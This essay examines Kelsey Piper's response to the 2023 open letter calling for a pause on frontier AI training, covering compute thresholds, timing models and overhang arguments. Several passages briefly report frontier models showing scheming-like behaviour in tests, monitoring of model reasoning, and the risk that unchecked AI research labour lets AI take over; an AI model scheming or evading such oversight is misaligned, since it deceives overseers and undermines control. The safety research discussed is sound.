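# Kelsey Piper's "Is it time for a pause?" and the case for pausing frontier AI training

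## What did the pause letter ask for, and how did Kelsey Piper answer it?

Kelsey Piper's *Is it time for a pause?* is a short essay on whether AI companies should temporarily stop training more powerful models. Piper, a journalist, published it on 30 March 2023, one day after the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, released an open letter calling for such a pause. She wanted AI development to slow down, but she doubted that the institute's proposed pause would do much good and thought a different, later pause mattered more.

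### GPT-4 and the letter

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 prompted the pause letter. The company, which also makes ChatGPT, described GPT-4 as less capable than people in many real-world situations but at human level on various professional and academic tests. On a simulated bar exam, it scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. These results made it a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

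A model of this kind learns to predict the next word during a training run, a long computation over a huge body of text. After GPT-4's training run, OpenAI spent six months aligning it, by which the company meant getting it to follow the user's intent within set limits. Alignment in the more ambitious sense that matters for the pause debate means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when those systems become powerful enough to take control away from people.

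The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but became public on 29 March. Its central request was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months". The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to cover all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

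Labs and independent experts would use the pause to jointly write safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit and oversee those protocols. Any system that complied should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI work would continue, and the institute wanted researchers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. In this debate, a pause therefore means a halt to training more powerful models, for a set time or until some condition holds, while other research and ordinary use continue.

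Developers were also to work with policymakers on a list of governance measures, which the institute offered as a minimum:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools for telling synthetic content from real, and for tracing leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
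- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption to come

The institute supported its timing by citing OpenAI, which had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute answered, "We agree. That point is now."

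Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everyone else who signed learned of it only when asked to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported more than 1,100 names on the first day. There were 27,565 by 5 May 2023, and the institute showed more than 31,000 in August 2026. Some early entries were false, because the letter leaked onto social media before the institute was ready and people maliciously added others' names. The prominent signatories whose names the institute vouched for include Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and three research scientists at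 DeepMind, Google's AI lab, but nobody listed as working at OpenAI.

### What the terms left open

Kahn noticed on the day of release that the letter didn't define a model's "power" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute addressed the missing definition. It wrote that most researchers agreed that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, was a good proxy for how powerful the model would be, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

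But nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute had been used to train GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such numbers, has since estimated the training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 21 trillion trillion, from the hardware and the length of the run, and it rates the estimate as low-precision. A regulator setting a compute limit at GPT-4's level in April 2023 would have needed either OpenAI's cooperation or a similarly rough estimate.

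Compute is also an imperfect measure of how powerful a model is. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would also soon lose its meaning. GPT-4's training run took 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center…* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size in a month. These problems would not have made a six-month pause unworkable in 2023, when very few companies could get near the threshold, but they would matter a good deal for a pause meant to last years.

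The length of the pause was unclear. "At least 6 months" sets a minimum but no maximum. Elsewhere in the letter, the institute wrote that powerful systems should be developed only if there was confidence that they would do good and that people could manage the risks. That looks like a condition for resuming, but the institute did not say who had to be confident or how they would show it. In the FAQ, it conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". For the six months themselves, it hoped only that companies racing one another would stop to coordinate, and that the proposal would gather political will for the rest of the work.

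Much of the first criticism came from people who rejected the whole idea. Kahn reported that Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and thought it would happen only if governments enforced it, which he considered bad policy. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that talk of overly powerful AI fed the hype and drew attention away from harms already occurring. Piper had different doubts, since she accepted nearly all of the institute's premises.

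### Piper's answer

Piper was then a staff writer at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and has since moved to the magazine The Argument. She wrote the blog Planned Obsolescence with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI forecasting at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is now at METR, which measures what AI models can do. They had just launched the blog, saying they wanted to make their thinking about AI accessible to readers outside the specialist forums.

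Piper opens her essay with her conclusion that the most important thing is to pause when the next model "would be powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely". If the choice were hers, she would also slow AI development immediately and later slow it further. Unlike a pause, a slowdown lets development continue at a deliberately lower rate.

Piper saw the matter as urgent because many people building these systems expected one that "forever changes our world" within three to five years. She thought they were reasonably likely to be wrong about that, but she was not sure, and she began to suspect they were entirely right if the period was extended to fifteen or twenty years. She thought the problem of making AI go well was very solvable but feared that people would not solve it in time, and she was far more hopeful if they had twenty years rather than five.

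Piper thought the training of much larger language models was the one kind of AI research that it might make sense to try to slow. AI research as a whole is spread across companies, universities, nonprofits and the internet, too widely for anyone to slow it by decree. Holding back larger models would also give alignment researchers more time with the models they already had. She called this period "an obvious golden age for alignment work" because, after decades of speculation, there were finally models capable enough to experiment on. Researchers could try to understand them, change their behaviour and catch them being deceptive. In her ideal world, she wrote, everyone would be pausing after GPT-4.

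Piper was unsure, however, whether "a six month pause right now would actually help", and she suspected that many signatories were unsure too. She had no strong opinion on whether signing was wise.

Her guess about the signatories was a good one. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* reported that Bengio said at the launch press conference that six months would not be enough and that more ambitious proposals would have to follow. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. These signatories mostly wanted to put public pressure on developers and regulators, or to get ordinary people to pay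 attention. The students acknowledge that their sample is small. The signatories' doubts also differed slightly from Piper's. Many thought the pause would not happen, and some also thought it was the wrong step, while Piper mainly questioned what good a pause would do if it did happen.

### Four worries about the letter

Piper's first worry was that the institute might have asked for the wrong thing. She preferred that labs commit to a dangerous-capability audit of each new generation of model, in which outsiders test whether the model can do serious harm. She was "much more excited" about requiring audits and oversight before the training of dangerous models than about pauses, which are hard to enforce. The institute wanted audits too, but its letter called for labs to produce the audited protocols during the pause, while Piper wanted labs to commit to audits directly, with or without a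 pause.

She also asked whether the request was too small. She believed that she and the signatories would broadly agree on something continuous, repeated and ultimately more ambitious than "a one-time six month pause". She did not know whether a small first step makes the larger ones easier, by creating common knowledge that there is a problem, or leaves people with a false idea of what solving it will take.

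Piper quoted the request in full, including "at least", but then treated it as a single six-month pause, which is narrower than the letter's wording. The institute could reply, on the wording alone, that it had set only a minimum. But the shorthand was common. The institute's own FAQ, published the day after her essay, described the request as a pause "for 6 months" and, like the letter, gave no procedure for extending it. A lab that stopped for six months and then resumed would have met the request as most people understood it. Her objection therefore still holds despite the misreading, though it applies more to what the institute left out than to what it wrote.

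Piper also worried about how the time would be used. She thought a pause of a few months would achieve little by itself, especially if it was voluntary and the least cooperative labs could ignore it. If labs then went straight back to building powerful models, people might conclude that the pause had been for show. But binding standards, good tests of whether models are dangerous and a larger national conversation could "change everything". The institute had named similar aims, though Piper was unsure whether anyone would carry them out during the pause.

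Piper's last worry was that the burden would fall unevenly. Most labs could not have trained anything larger than GPT-4 in the next six months anyway, so the pause might well have affected only OpenAI. The institute knew this and saw it as an advantage, because the request was specific and applied to very few companies. Piper saw it as a defect, arguing that rules win less support when they look like an attack on a commercial rival, and that a pause binding only the leader could intensify the race it was meant to ease. She preferred a policy that would burden every lab.

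Musk, who signed the letter, had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, and by March 2023 he was reportedly working on a competitor. Piper noted the cynical reading, that he wanted time for his own lab to catch up, but wrote that she did not think it was "the whole story". She did think that many people at large labs were looking for safety measures that also served their commercial interests. Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. It was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and Epoch estimates that it used about 22 times as much as GPT-4. The release confirms that Musk had a commercial stake, but it doesn't show why he signed.

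### Small steps, and the pause that matters most

Piper proposed a series of short pauses instead. She expected "a marathon, not a sprint", with each generation of language models more powerful and more frightening than the last. Ideally, developers would pause to do a lot of safety testing, make models slightly bigger, then pause and test again, repeating this on the way to AI that transforms the world. Pausing this many times would amount to slowing down.

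She did not expect the world to work that way, so she returned to her opening claim that if only one pause is achievable, it should come when the next model would be able to replace humans entirely. This late pause (the label is not Piper's) should last as long as alignment research needs, with existing models helping to do that research. It depends on someone recognising when to start it, which she called the "harder, more complicated task". She thought an early pause was "mostly valuable insofar as it helps us build towards" that task.

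By this measure, she wrote, the letter "might help, or it might hurt." She said she empathised a great deal with the people calling for a pause, and ended by repeating that, if it were up to her, AI development would slow down now and slow down even more later.

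## What would a pause achieve, and would it achieve more now or later?

Piper's case for slowing down depends on alignment researchers using the extra time to study existing models. Their findings could then be ready before anyone built something more dangerous. That would make a misaligned AI less likely to take control from people than if it had arrived sooner.

For research during a pause to make AI safer, the findings have to carry over to stronger models, developers have to apply them, and the pause has to last long enough for researchers to produce them. Piper expected a lot of progress on the open questions in alignment over five years, which is ten times as long as a six-month pause.

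### Does alignment research need stronger models?

Some of the most important problems may appear only in models stronger than the ones researchers have, in which case a freeze would hold back alignment research too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that until AI reaches human level, researchers have no access to the systems that will matter most and don't know what designs those systems will use.

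The record since 2023 gives some support to both sides. In an interview on the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, Piper's co-author on the blog, revisited what she had said on the show two and a half years earlier. She had already discussed probes, which read a model's internal activity and can flag dangerous conversations, and monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Both are now common, and researchers did not have to wait for a much stronger model to start on either.

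But Cotra had also expected models to scheme more as they became smarter, especially once developers relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that this had "definitely happened". In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several frontier models. They also stress-tested an early method for reducing it. The models they tested were much more capable than GPT-4. If training had stopped in March 2023, researchers would probably have had less of this behaviour to study and less reason to trust that a remedy would work on a stronger system.

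This objection is stronger against a long freeze at one level of capability than against slower progress. If each generation of models brings new failures, researchers need time with each generation, and rapid releases leave them studying models that are about to become obsolete. Piper prefers small increases in capability with testing in between, which would give researchers both stronger models and time to study them. A six-month pause in 2023 would not have set alignment research back much either, because GPT-4 was two weeks old and researchers had hardly begun working on it. How much a month of research improves safety at any stage remains very uncertain, and most of the disagreement about timing comes down to guesses about that.

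### The price of waiting

Piper acknowledged that a pause could delay life-saving medical advances. In a companion post on the downsides of caution, she responded to a Twitter user who had asked supporters of a moratorium to think of people with terminal illnesses that AI might help cure. About 150,000 people die every day, she wrote, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI that could do their work might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. She argued that someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should therefore see a good chance of one within years of such AI being developed.

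Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted to slow down because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. She added that she was assuming little progress on building such systems safely.

As a rough illustration, suppose that advanced AI would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived, and that a six-month pause would delay it by six months. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 27 million people, or 0.33% of everyone alive, would die during the delay. Counting only people now alive, the pause would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by a third of a percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.67%.

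Whether six months of research would reduce the risk enough for a pause to save lives on balance depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If researchers can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they remove about 5% of it in six months. Starting from a 10% risk, that is half a percentage point, and the pause prevents more deaths than it causes. Starting from a 1% risk, it is only a twentieth of a point, and the pause causes several times as many deaths as it prevents. At this rate of progress, the starting risk must be above about 6% for the pause to save lives on balance.

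Several of the assumptions make the pause look more harmful than it would be. New treatments need trials, factories and distribution, so deaths would not stop as soon as the AI arrived. Specialised medical AI could keep improving during a pause that covered only the largest language models. The delay might also be shorter than the pause if unused computing power built up in the meantime, although that hardware overhang would bring its own dangers. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will consider extinction far worse than it is in the calculation, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the wait.

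On the other side, the calculation leaves out extreme poverty, illness that doesn't kill, and the suffering of animals on factory farms, all of which Piper thought faster progress could relieve. It also assumes that the pause lowers the risk. If labs stopped for six months and learned nothing, the pause would delay progress without making AI any safer.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom approaches the timing question with a more formal model, and he too counts only people now alive. In its basic version, people have a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year until someone launches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. That gives them 40 more years on average. If the launch goes well, better medicine cuts the yearly risk to 1 in 1,400, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country today. If it goes badly, everyone dies. Safety research reduces the chance of a bad launch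 by a fixed share each year. For a launch after t years, with a chance P(t) of going badly, the expected remaining life in years is:

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − P(t))

The part before the plus sign is the number of years people live before the launch. The rest is the number of years they can expect to live afterwards, allowing for the chance that they die while waiting and the chance that the launch kills them.

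If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.1 months. By then the risk is down to about 18.6%, and after that the deaths during any further wait outweigh the gain in safety. If the starting risk is 5% and falls at the same rate, it is best to launch immediately.

The wait is short largely because the model assumes a death rate of 1 in 40 a year. This rate gives a realistic average lifespan, but it also means that 2.5% of people die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are still well below the ages at which death becomes likely. If 0.75% replaces 2.5% and nothing else changes, the formula gives a best wait of about eleven years, or somewhat less after allowing for today's population growing older. So the basic model is good evidence that waiting does harm,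 but poor evidence that the best wait is a matter of months.

In a fuller version, which bears directly on whether to pause early or late, Bostrom distinguishes the years before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) from any pause between AGI becoming available and its general release. He expects safety work to speed up sharply once AGI is available, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help them. He expects the gains to shrink as they solve the easier problems.

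In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year. Once AGI is available, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before progress slows again. Those four months remove about 30% of the remaining risk, as much as seven years of work at the earlier rate. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause lasts 9.4 months. Bostrom also discounts future years in this version, so the death rate matters less. When he reduces the death rate to 1 in 1,400 from the start of the pause, the best pause lengthens only to 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in this scenario decision-makers who could also bring AGI forward would do best to skip the five years and then pause.

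The numbers that favour a late pause are assumptions. A month with the real system is plausibly worth more than a month with its predecessors, but twenty times more is a guess. Bostrom's pause also begins later than Piper's, when AGI is already available. Hers gives up some of the benefit of studying the dangerous system but avoids building it first, which looks better to anyone who doubts that a lab could contain it.

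Critics have mostly challenged the ethics of Bostrom's argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and considers how well living people's lives would go rather than what they want. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks the developers of superintelligence should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building it, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

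In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered similar complaints by saying that he would not argue for this standpoint as the right one overall, but that it is worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. He also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. This is a reasonable defence, but it limits what anyone can conclude about a pause from the waiting times. Bostrom's earlier work found that when future generations count, even very long delays can be worth it if they lower the risk of extinction.

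### Could anyone still stop at human level?

The value of a late pause depends on how likely it is to happen, as well as how much it might achieve per month. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that waiting makes a pause less likely. By human level he means AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. He thinks pausing now would be hard too, but gives several reasons why it would be easier than pausing at human level.

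The most obvious obstacle to pausing later is money. Human-level AI would be enormously valuable, so companies would have more to lose by stopping and would lobby harder against it. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up the development of stronger AI. Dickens expects it to be better at the latter, because AI tends to do best on tasks with measurable results, and capability is easy to measure. Enforcement would also be more difficult. If one person with the latest model can do what used to take a team of PhDs, secret projects become much harder to catch.

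Dickens also doubts the plan in which a responsible company builds a lead and uses it to work on safety at the last moment. Stopping would certainly hurt the company, and a rival might cause the disaster anyway, while the danger of continuing would be uncertain. He doesn't expect the company's leaders to assess the risk rationally under that pressure. More generally, he expects AI that can replace human labour to change society so much that earlier plans may no longer apply.

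Dickens acknowledges that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it starts to take their jobs. That could create enough political will to outweigh the economic incentive to continue. He hopes it will, but doesn't think this is a reason to put off trying for a pause.

Dickens argues that a late pause would be harder, but he doesn't estimate how much harder. If a late pause added five times as much safety as an early one but was only a fifth as likely to happen, the expected benefit would be the same. At the rates Bostrom assumes, a late pause would remain the better choice even if it were much less likely. On more modest assumptions about what researchers gain by waiting, Dickens's reasons could easily make an early pause the better choice.

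An early pause could also affect the prospects for a later one. When the Effective Altruism Forum republished Piper's essay, a reader pointed to the idea that the world has a limited budget of delays, which it might do better to save for seriously dangerous systems. That would be a good reason to wait if each pause used up goodwill. But a successful early pause could give governments and companies practice, and show the public that stopping is possible. Piper valued an early pause mainly for this kind of preparation, though another reader doubted that practice justified what he considered a bad policy. Bostrom lists the opposite danger, that people conclude an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. There is no previous AI pause to learn from, so this part of the dispute is mostly speculation about politics.

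Cotra's plan would capture some of the benefit of a late pause without requiring a complete halt. During what she calls "crunch time", when AI is greatly speeding up AI research but people are still in control, developers would shift much of their AI labour from building stronger models to making them safe. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some use of AI in their published safety plans and intend to rely on it more as it improves.

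It is hard to decide how far to trust that labour. Cotra said that checking everything the AIs produce slows the work down, but that if people don't, they "hand the AIs the power to take over". Piper's late pause has the same problem, since she wanted existing models to help with alignment, but an open-ended halt would at least leave time for checking. Cotra's plan also requires a developer to divert part of its effort from its next model while rivals may be putting all their effort into theirs. Dickens expects leaders to talk themselves into continuing in a very similar situation.

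### How near is that point?

Cotra expects AI to outdo the best human experts at every task they can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. AI that can do a large share of AI research could come sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that, without human help, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March.

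*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). These figures cover work that staff chose to hand over, so they don't mean that agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research. Completing a task of a few hours is also far from carrying out a research programme, and even further from replacing humans entirely.

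Even so, the change has been quick. In 2025, a METR trial found that AI tools slowed software developers down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

A pause that began in December 2026 would therefore differ a good deal from the one proposed in 2023. Alignment researchers would have capable AI assistants throughout, and would get some of the benefit that Bostrom and Cotra expect from waiting. They would also be studying models much closer to the ones that worried Piper. The uneven results suggest that it will be hard to tell which model is the last before the danger point, and a developer that waits for the most useful moment to pause could easily miss it. Negotiations would also take up some of the remaining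 time. Dickens points out that by the time governments have the support and rules they need, pausing as soon as possible may already mean pausing at human-level AI.

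## How could a six-month pause fail or make matters worse?

Piper warned that a pause could make the race fiercer. The pause would set the limit at GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained and its rivals had not. In her scenario, OpenAI would wait six months to train GPT-5 while other labs rushed to build models as large as GPT-4, which the pause allowed. When the pause ended, OpenAI would have a smaller lead and feel more pressure to get ahead again. It might then start a larger training run than it had planned.

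This scenario depends on three things that were uncertain in March 2023. OpenAI had to be planning a larger training run within six months, or the pause would not have delayed it. Its rivals had to be able to go faster than they already were, and OpenAI had to have the chips or the money for an even larger run afterwards.

Piper also mentioned two simpler ways the pause could fail. If uncooperative labs ignored it, only the more careful ones would lose time, and if nobody used the six months well, it would be harder to get agreement on a later pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised a similar problem at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he wondered what developers would do when the six months were up, and whether they would pause for another six.

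### Barnett's hardware overhang

The researcher Matthew Barnett thought a pause could be dangerous even if every developer obeyed it. A reader quoted his Twitter threads in the discussion under Piper's essay. AI improves through both larger training runs and better algorithms. A limit on large runs doesn't stop the algorithms from improving, and it leaves companies with computing power they would otherwise have used. He argued that once the limit ended, the biggest companies could immediately train larger models than ever before, and that a longer pause would lead to a bigger jump.

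Barnett considers a sudden jump in AI capabilities more dangerous than gradual growth to the same level. Gradual growth lets researchers try their safety methods on each slightly stronger model and fix what fails, but after a jump those methods may have to work the first time.

Governments could avoid the jump by lifting the limit slowly. Barnett agrees that this is possible in theory but thinks relying on it would be very risky. If a war broke out, for example, the United States might drop the limit at once to develop powerful AI. He also expects supporters of a pause to respond to the growing overhang by extending the pause, which would make the overhang larger.

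Like Piper, he worried that a pause could shrink OpenAI's lead. He thought one developer well ahead of the rest was safer than several close together, because it could slow down as its models became dangerous without being overtaken.

### How big would the jump be?

Suppose the largest feasible training run grows g-fold a year and companies keep buying chips during the pause. After t years, the largest feasible run will be gᵗ times its original size, so after a six-month pause it will be √g times as large.

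Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. At that rate, a six-month pause would allow compute to jump by a factor of about 2.2 when training resumed, with a range of 2 to 2.4.

The jump would be smaller if companies also held back their spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, which together roughly account for the fivefold growth. If companies spent the same amount on their largest run after a six-month pause as before it, only the improvement in chips would make the run larger, by about 22%.

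| Growth in the largest feasible run | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 5 times a year | 2.2 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 6 times a year | 2.4 times | 6 times | 216 times |
| Spending frozen, chips improve 49% a year | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |

In 2023 companies would probably have kept buying chips through a six-month pause, because they also needed them to serve users. The fivefold rate is much less plausible over three years, because companies would have to prepare for a run that cost about 43 times as much as the last one, with no stronger models to sell in the meantime. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, which need no new chips but take more time to finish, so they can't produce an immediate jump.

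Barnett gave the example of companies suddenly being able to scale up their runs a millionfold. At growth of 5 times a year, that overhang would take about eight and a half years to build. The jump after six months would be smaller than some ordinary steps between models. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that GPT-4.5 took about three times as much training compute as GPT-4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, people widely saw GPT-4.5 as disappointing.

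Better algorithms could add to the jump, depending on how regulators defined the limit. Under a limit on compute, developers could use better algorithms immediately in the models they could still train. Under a limit on capability, which is closer to the letter's wording, the gains would come only after the pause. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halves about every nine months. If language models improve at the same rate, the effective jump after six months is about 3.5 times.

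These figures assume that developers would jump straight to where they would have been without a pause. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman contrasts this with growth resuming at its old rate, and he expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two. Barnett's two objections depend on opposite assumptions about this, so a critic of the pause can't count both harms in full. If OpenAI can return to its old path at once, there is a large jump, but OpenAI also recovers most of its lead. If it has to resume from where it stopped, it loses ground to its rivals, but there is no jump.

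*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that an overhang may also make a pause less useful without making it harmful, and that critics often blur this distinction. For a six-month pause, the numbers support only the claim that the pause would be less useful. Developers often scale up by two or three times in one step, and researchers would have had six months to prepare for this one. The overhang is a much better argument against a pause of several years that ends suddenly.

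### What developers trained after the letter

Asked about other countries, the Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" The point applies to companies too. GPT-4's training run alone took about three months, and a rival would have needed the chips, data and expertise before it could start. But rivals could have made OpenAI nervous just by ending the pause closer to it than they would otherwise have been.

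Developers never agreed to a pause, so nobody could observe its effects directly. But the companies' statements at the time show whom it would have affected.

OpenAI said it had no larger run under way. At an MIT event on 13 April 2023, Altman complained that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said (SiliconANGLE, 2023). At the Senate hearing in May, he said that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. (The transcript mistakenly runs this answer into a question from Senator Josh Hawley.) Those six months ended in mid-November, several weeks after a six-month pause starting in late March would have ended.

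However, Altman was talking about GPT-5, while the institute wanted to stop anything more powerful than GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he also told the MIT audience OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that had their own safety issues. So his statements don't establish that OpenAI would have met the institute's terms.

Meanwhile, Google announced on 10 May 2023 that Gemini, its next-generation model, was "still in training" (Google, 2023). Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 2.4 times as many as GPT-4, though this too is a low-precision estimate. Ultra was the first model in Epoch AI's list trained with clearly more compute than GPT-4. Google introduced the first Gemini models in December 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro two months later (Google, 2024).

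Piper was probably wrong to suspect that the pause would affect only OpenAI, though she wrote only that this "may well be" the case, and Google had not yet announced Gemini. She seems to have been right that most labs could not have trained anything larger within six months.

These statements also make her scenario look less likely. If OpenAI had no plans for a larger run, a pause would have set it back little and given it little reason to respond with an even bigger one. Google would have had more to lose, because a compute limit at GPT-4's level would have stopped Gemini Ultra's training a little under halfway, on Epoch AI's estimates. The pause would still have affected the companies unevenly, but it might have helped OpenAI, which already had GPT-4 on the market, keep its lead over Google, its closest rival, for longer.

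Other developers reached GPT-4's scale without the help of a pause. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists more than 30 models from 12 developers that were trained with over 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, and GPT-4 was the first. That threshold is only about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, but eight developers matched or exceeded the full amount: Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. The count of eight is approximate because Epoch AI inferred some of the compute figures from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

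We can't tell from this history what a real pause would have done. OpenAI could have changed its plans at any time, so its rivals never had a guaranteed six months to catch up. Altman also spoke after the letter came out, when he had reason to sound cautious. The other labs were already hurrying. A pause might not have sped them up, or it might have attracted more investment by giving them a clear opportunity. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4.5 until February 2025, but a company that chooses when to train its next model may behave differently from one that has just had to stop.

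### Did the letter succeed without a pause?

Some supporters thought the letter's publicity mattered more than the pause itself. In a comment on Piper's essay, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that the letter's main benefit was to raise public awareness of AI risk. He argued that it had made the subject respectable for politicians and journalists, which was probably worth far more than six months without larger models. Another commenter, JP Addison, thought a six-month pause would not be worth a fiercer race, but hoped the letter would help people recognise the problem together. Like Piper, he ended up unsure.

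Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and organised the letter, took a similar view six months later. He told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop work on models more powerful than GPT-4. He said that many corporate leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause, but that they were trapped in a "race to the bottom" in which no company could pause alone. He still considered the letter a success and said its impact was greater than he had expected, pointing to the Senate hearings and the AI safety summit that Britain was to host in November. He also said the letter had made it socially acceptable to express alarm about AI.

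Tegmark was judging his own project, and the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have drawn politicians' attention anyway. Still, the Senate hearing gives his account some support, since Hawley asked the witnesses directly whether the signatories were right. But the senators were much more interested in licensing and liability than in a pause. Senator Cory Booker predicted there would be no pause, because "nobody's pausing" and "this thing is a race". Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that the rest of the world would not wait. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause wasn't realistic. He had signed to draw attention to the problems, and he preferred to delay releasing AI systems to very large numbers of people until outsiders had reviewed them.

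### The forum debate of September 2023

By September 2023, few people who worried about AI risk were defending a six-month pause as a policy in itself. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, held that month, participants mostly argued about longer or more conditional pauses. Some wanted to halt frontier training until regulators could check new models. One participant, Holly Elmore, wanted campaigners to take the case for a pause directly to the public.

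The participants generally agreed that AI could be dangerous. They disagreed mainly about how difficult alignment would be, and so whether a pause would remove more risk than it created. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that alignment was going well. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well, and that they would learn most by correcting mistakes in each new model. She argued that a pause would interrupt that work, create an overhang, and drive research underground or to countries with weaker safety rules. Her opponents replied that a model can behave well under supervision and still have other aims. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found behaviour resembling scheming, which makes this reply more plausible, though they found it by testing stronger models, as Belrose wanted.

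Belrose's version of the overhang argument is also mainly about long pauses. She assumed that chip performance per dollar would double every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years but only about 15% in six months.

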